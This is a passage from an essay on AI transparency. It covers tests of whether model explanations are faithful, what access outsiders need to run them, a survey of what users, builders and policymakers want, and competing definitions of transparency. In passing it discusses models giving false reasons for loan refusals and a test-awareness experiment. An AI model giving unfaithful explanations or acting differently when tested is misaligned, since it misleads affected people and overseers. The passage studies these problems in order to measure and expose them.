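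> For version 2.1, we compared 1,000 pairs of applications that differed in one item, running each application 20 times. The item clearly changed the share of refusals in 120 pairs. The assessments gave it as a reason in 42 of these (35%). Two people checked a sample of the judge model's verdicts and disagreed with 8%.

An entry like this would be shorter than the section on a single benchmark in many system cards. It includes the version and the test, and makes clear that 35% is not a general faithfulness score.

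### Tests that need access to the model

How much a developer releases also determines which tests outsiders can run, and therefore which definitions of faithfulness they can apply. The requirements are roughly these:

- **Answers and explanations** are enough for inserting words into the input, planting hints, and checking whether an explanation helps an observer predict other answers. For hint tests on a chain of thought, the developer also has to show the full text, since a summary might omit the acknowledgement.
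- **Probabilities** are necessary for measures such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which track changes in the model's confidence.
- **Control over the chain of thought** is necessary for corrupting a step and making the model continue from there.
- **Weights** are necessary for weakening the knowledge behind a reasoning step, swapping internal states between two applicants, or repeating Anthropic's experiment on test awareness.

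Outsiders can run all of these tests on OLMo. With a closed model, they may have only its answers and explanations. A closed model could therefore have a better public record than an open one only because nobody outside the company could run the tests it would fail.

Access to the training data helps researchers interpret tests of whether a model relies on its chain of thought. If a model has seen a test question and its answer during training, it may be able to answer without any reasoning. Its answer would then stay the same when researchers delete the chain of thought, and they might wrongly infer that the model also ignores its reasoning on new questions. Researchers can search OLMo's public training data for the question, but they can't do this for a model that has public weights and secret data.

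A developer could inform the public about its model's faithfulness without publishing the weights or data. It could give an independent auditor temporary access to both and publish the auditor's findings.

### What users, builders and policymakers want

The comparison so far assumes that people want to know why a model produced its output. Smith and colleagues asked 400 users, builders and policymakers how important they considered 13 transparency features. They also asked whether each feature was available in the generative AI tool the respondents had used most recently, or in one they used regularly. Six of the features concerned the use of a tool and included source citations, plain-language explanations and confidence indicators. The other seven concerned governance and included information about training data, public documentation, independent audits and ways to seek redress.

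The researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of respondents who said the feature was available. If a feature had an average importance of 85 and 30% of respondents said their tool offered it, the gap would be 55 points.

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the features (0–100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average perceived availability | 47% | 65% | 60% |
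| Know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The groups gave the features almost the same importance on average, so the gaps differ mainly because the groups had different beliefs about what was available. However, users rated citations more highly than the other groups did, and policymakers put more weight on training data and independent audits. Users' largest gap was for confidence indicators, at 55 points, compared with 29 for builders and 30 for policymakers.

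Model cards and system cards are not reaching most users, and even users who knew of system cards rated them less useful than builders did (69 out of 100, compared with 80). Smith and colleagues want the same information to appear in forms that non-specialists can find and understand, rather than for developers to publish less documentation.

The gaps are hard to interpret because they subtract a percentage of people from a rating. They also depend on perceived availability. For example, 80% of builders but only 66% of users thought privacy information was available, which could mean that builders know where to look or that the two groups use different tools. The percentages exclude the many respondents who didn't know what was available, including 121 who couldn't say whether independent audits existed.

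The results from specific scenarios are more informative because people had to choose three features instead of rating nearly everything as important. In a simple, low-stakes task, all three groups most often chose sources, explanations and confidence indicators. When users imagined asking a health question, the share who chose information on what the tool should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. When builders had to choose between AI models, the share who picked at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%.

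Policymakers' choices changed much less in a scenario about preparing a policy briefing. Smith and colleagues suggest this was because the policymakers were still judging a chatbot's answer, as an ordinary user would, rather than making a regulatory decision. If so, what people want to know depends at least partly on their task, not only on their profession.

The survey did not test whether any explanation was true, and faithfulness was not among the 13 features. A user whose chatbot gives convincing but false explanations would correctly report that explanations are available, and her answer would shrink the gap.

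Many users may not need faithful explanations for their purposes. One participant in a follow-up discussion wanted sources "so that we can make sure that the information is accurate". For that purpose, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at its answer, as long as the source supports it. But a refused loan applicant would need a faithful explanation to learn why the model recommended refusal, because no outside source can tell her.

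### One definition, the purpose or separate terms

There are three main views on how to handle the many meanings of "transparency": treat one definition as primary, choose a definition to suit the purpose, or replace the word with more specific terms.

Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, offer a version of the first. They list seven meanings of transparency from fields such as public policy, data processing and fairness, and argue that people who use the word often talk past one another. They propose a single ideal for judging the others: information should be understandable to the person who receives it, help explain what a user has seen the system do, and be true, sufficiently complete and not intended to deceive.

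The best argument for this ideal is that it stops a company from treating disclosure as an end in itself. A supplier would fall short if it published a long and accurate model card while its model gave applicants false reasons, because the card doesn't help them with the decisions they received. Mei and colleagues apply the ideal strictly. They doubt that heat maps and similar methods are honest explanations for ordinary users, because these may not show what caused an output, and they prefer explanations that do.

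But a definition built around users leaves out some people with good reasons to ask questions. The novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her book may never have used the model, so information about users' experience with it would not answer her question. The parts of the ideal can also conflict. A full scoring formula, for example, is true and complete, but few applicants would understand it. Mei and colleagues recognise this tension, but the ideal includes no rule for how much completeness to give up for clarity.

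Liao and Wortman Vaughan start from people's goals instead. This approach explains why reasonable people ask for different things, and Smith and colleagues' scenarios provide some support for it. It also gives practical guidance, as it did when the Court of Justice decided what CK was entitled to know about her credit score.

The difficulty is deciding whose purpose counts. The bank, which writes the letters, could decide that their purpose is to help customers understand lending. A clear and friendly letter that gives a false reason might then do well in a survey of readers. An explanation's purpose can determine which facts it should include and in how much detail, but those facts should have to be true whatever the purpose.

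Others would rather use separate terms. Smith and colleagues partly do this by suggesting the term "disclosure laws" for laws that mainly require companies to reveal the use of AI, such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 942. Calling these transparency laws may give the impression that legislators have dealt with the whole problem, although only 13–15% of users and builders considered such disclosure a priority, compared with a third of policymakers.

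Separate terms make claims easier to check. If the supplier says only that its model is transparent, an auditor first has to ask what that means. She can start looking for counterevidence right away if the supplier instead says that it has published all the loan files, or that in 35% of tested cases the assessments cite the item that changed the outcome. The supplier also can't answer a question about the assessments by pointing to the published files.

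The new terms can be ambiguous too. "Faithfulness" has two meanings in research on language models, and even under one meaning, a model's measured faithfulness can depend on who does the scoring. Separate terms could also make it easier for companies to advertise what they do best and omit the rest. They may also hide connections, such as Google's finding that a detail of the training changed what the model's reasoning revealed.

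These are reasons to state claims in more detail, and they give little support for returning to a single word. Separate terms are therefore best for claims about a particular model, and the purpose can determine which claims to ask for. "Transparency" is still a convenient name for the whole subject, and legislators are unlikely to stop using it. But if the bank advertises a transparent loan model without saying more, the applicant can't tell whether it means the model's mechanism, its explanations or the supplier's disclosures.
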